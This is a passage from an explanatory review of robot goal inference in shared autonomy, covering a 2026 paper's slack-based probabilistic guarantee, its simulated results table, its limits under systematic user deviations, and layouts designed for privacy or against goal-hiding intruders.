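More recent work adds a guarantee but returns to a simple model of the user. Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, consider someone steering a robot arm with a joystick towards one of several objects. They assume that the user pushes straight towards the object, with random errors at each step. The robot compares how efficient the movement so far would be for each object. For each wrong object, they calculate a safety margin:

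slack = average lead of the true goal − z × standard deviation of the lead

The lead is the logarithm of how many times more probable the true goal is than the other one. The number z depends on the robot's allowed error rate and the number of objects. For a 5% error rate, z is 1.64 with two objects and 2.45 with eight. If the average lead is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the slack is therefore 1.5 with two objects and 0.3 with eight. When the slack is positive for every pair of objects, the true goal should rank first at least 95% of the time. The program looks for the arrangement with the highest minimum slack.

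In six simulated scenes, the researchers compared the best arrangement they found with the average of 30 random ones. The table gives their reported figures.

| Objects | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, optimised | Seconds to infer, random | Seconds to infer, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 100% | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 3 (desk) | 91% | 100% | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| 3 (breakfast) | 100% | 100% | 9.9 | 9.5 |
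| 3 (kitchen) | 93% | 100% | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 88% | 100% | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 25% | 54% | 10.9 | 9.6 |

The paper's text gives different figures for some scenes, so the size of the benefit in them is uncertain. It reports an improvement from 67% to 97% for eight objects, and says the optimised desk arrangement was faster, at 4.1 seconds compared with 7.2. The guarantee didn't apply with eight objects because the slack was −0.99.

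The guarantee also covers only random slips, not systematic deviations. If a person always swings their arm to the left before reaching for a cup, and another object stands on the left, the robot could infer the wrong goal far more often than 5% of the time. The simulation couldn't reveal this weakness because it used straight-line users, and Tung, Gupta and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work. The program could replace the straight line with real users' typical paths and the variation around them, both taken from recordings.

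### People who would rather not show their goals

A layout that reveals people's goals to a helpful robot also reveals them to anyone else watching. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) treats privacy as another possible design aim, with the layout chosen to keep people's goals hidden for as long as possible. In the small town, a designer who wanted to protect the privacy of shortest-path walkers would leave A open, because it lets them take three steps without revealing where they are going.

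People may also change how they act once they know why a layout has changed. Yeoh Lab lists a 2017 project that models this as a game in which an attacker chooses a route knowing that a defender is watching and may have closed some roads. The players whose behaviour trained Kasumba and colleagues' model saw only one goal and had no reason to hide it. A design based on their habits might work well for a cook who wants help, but it could fail against an intruder who takes the canal route because most people don't.
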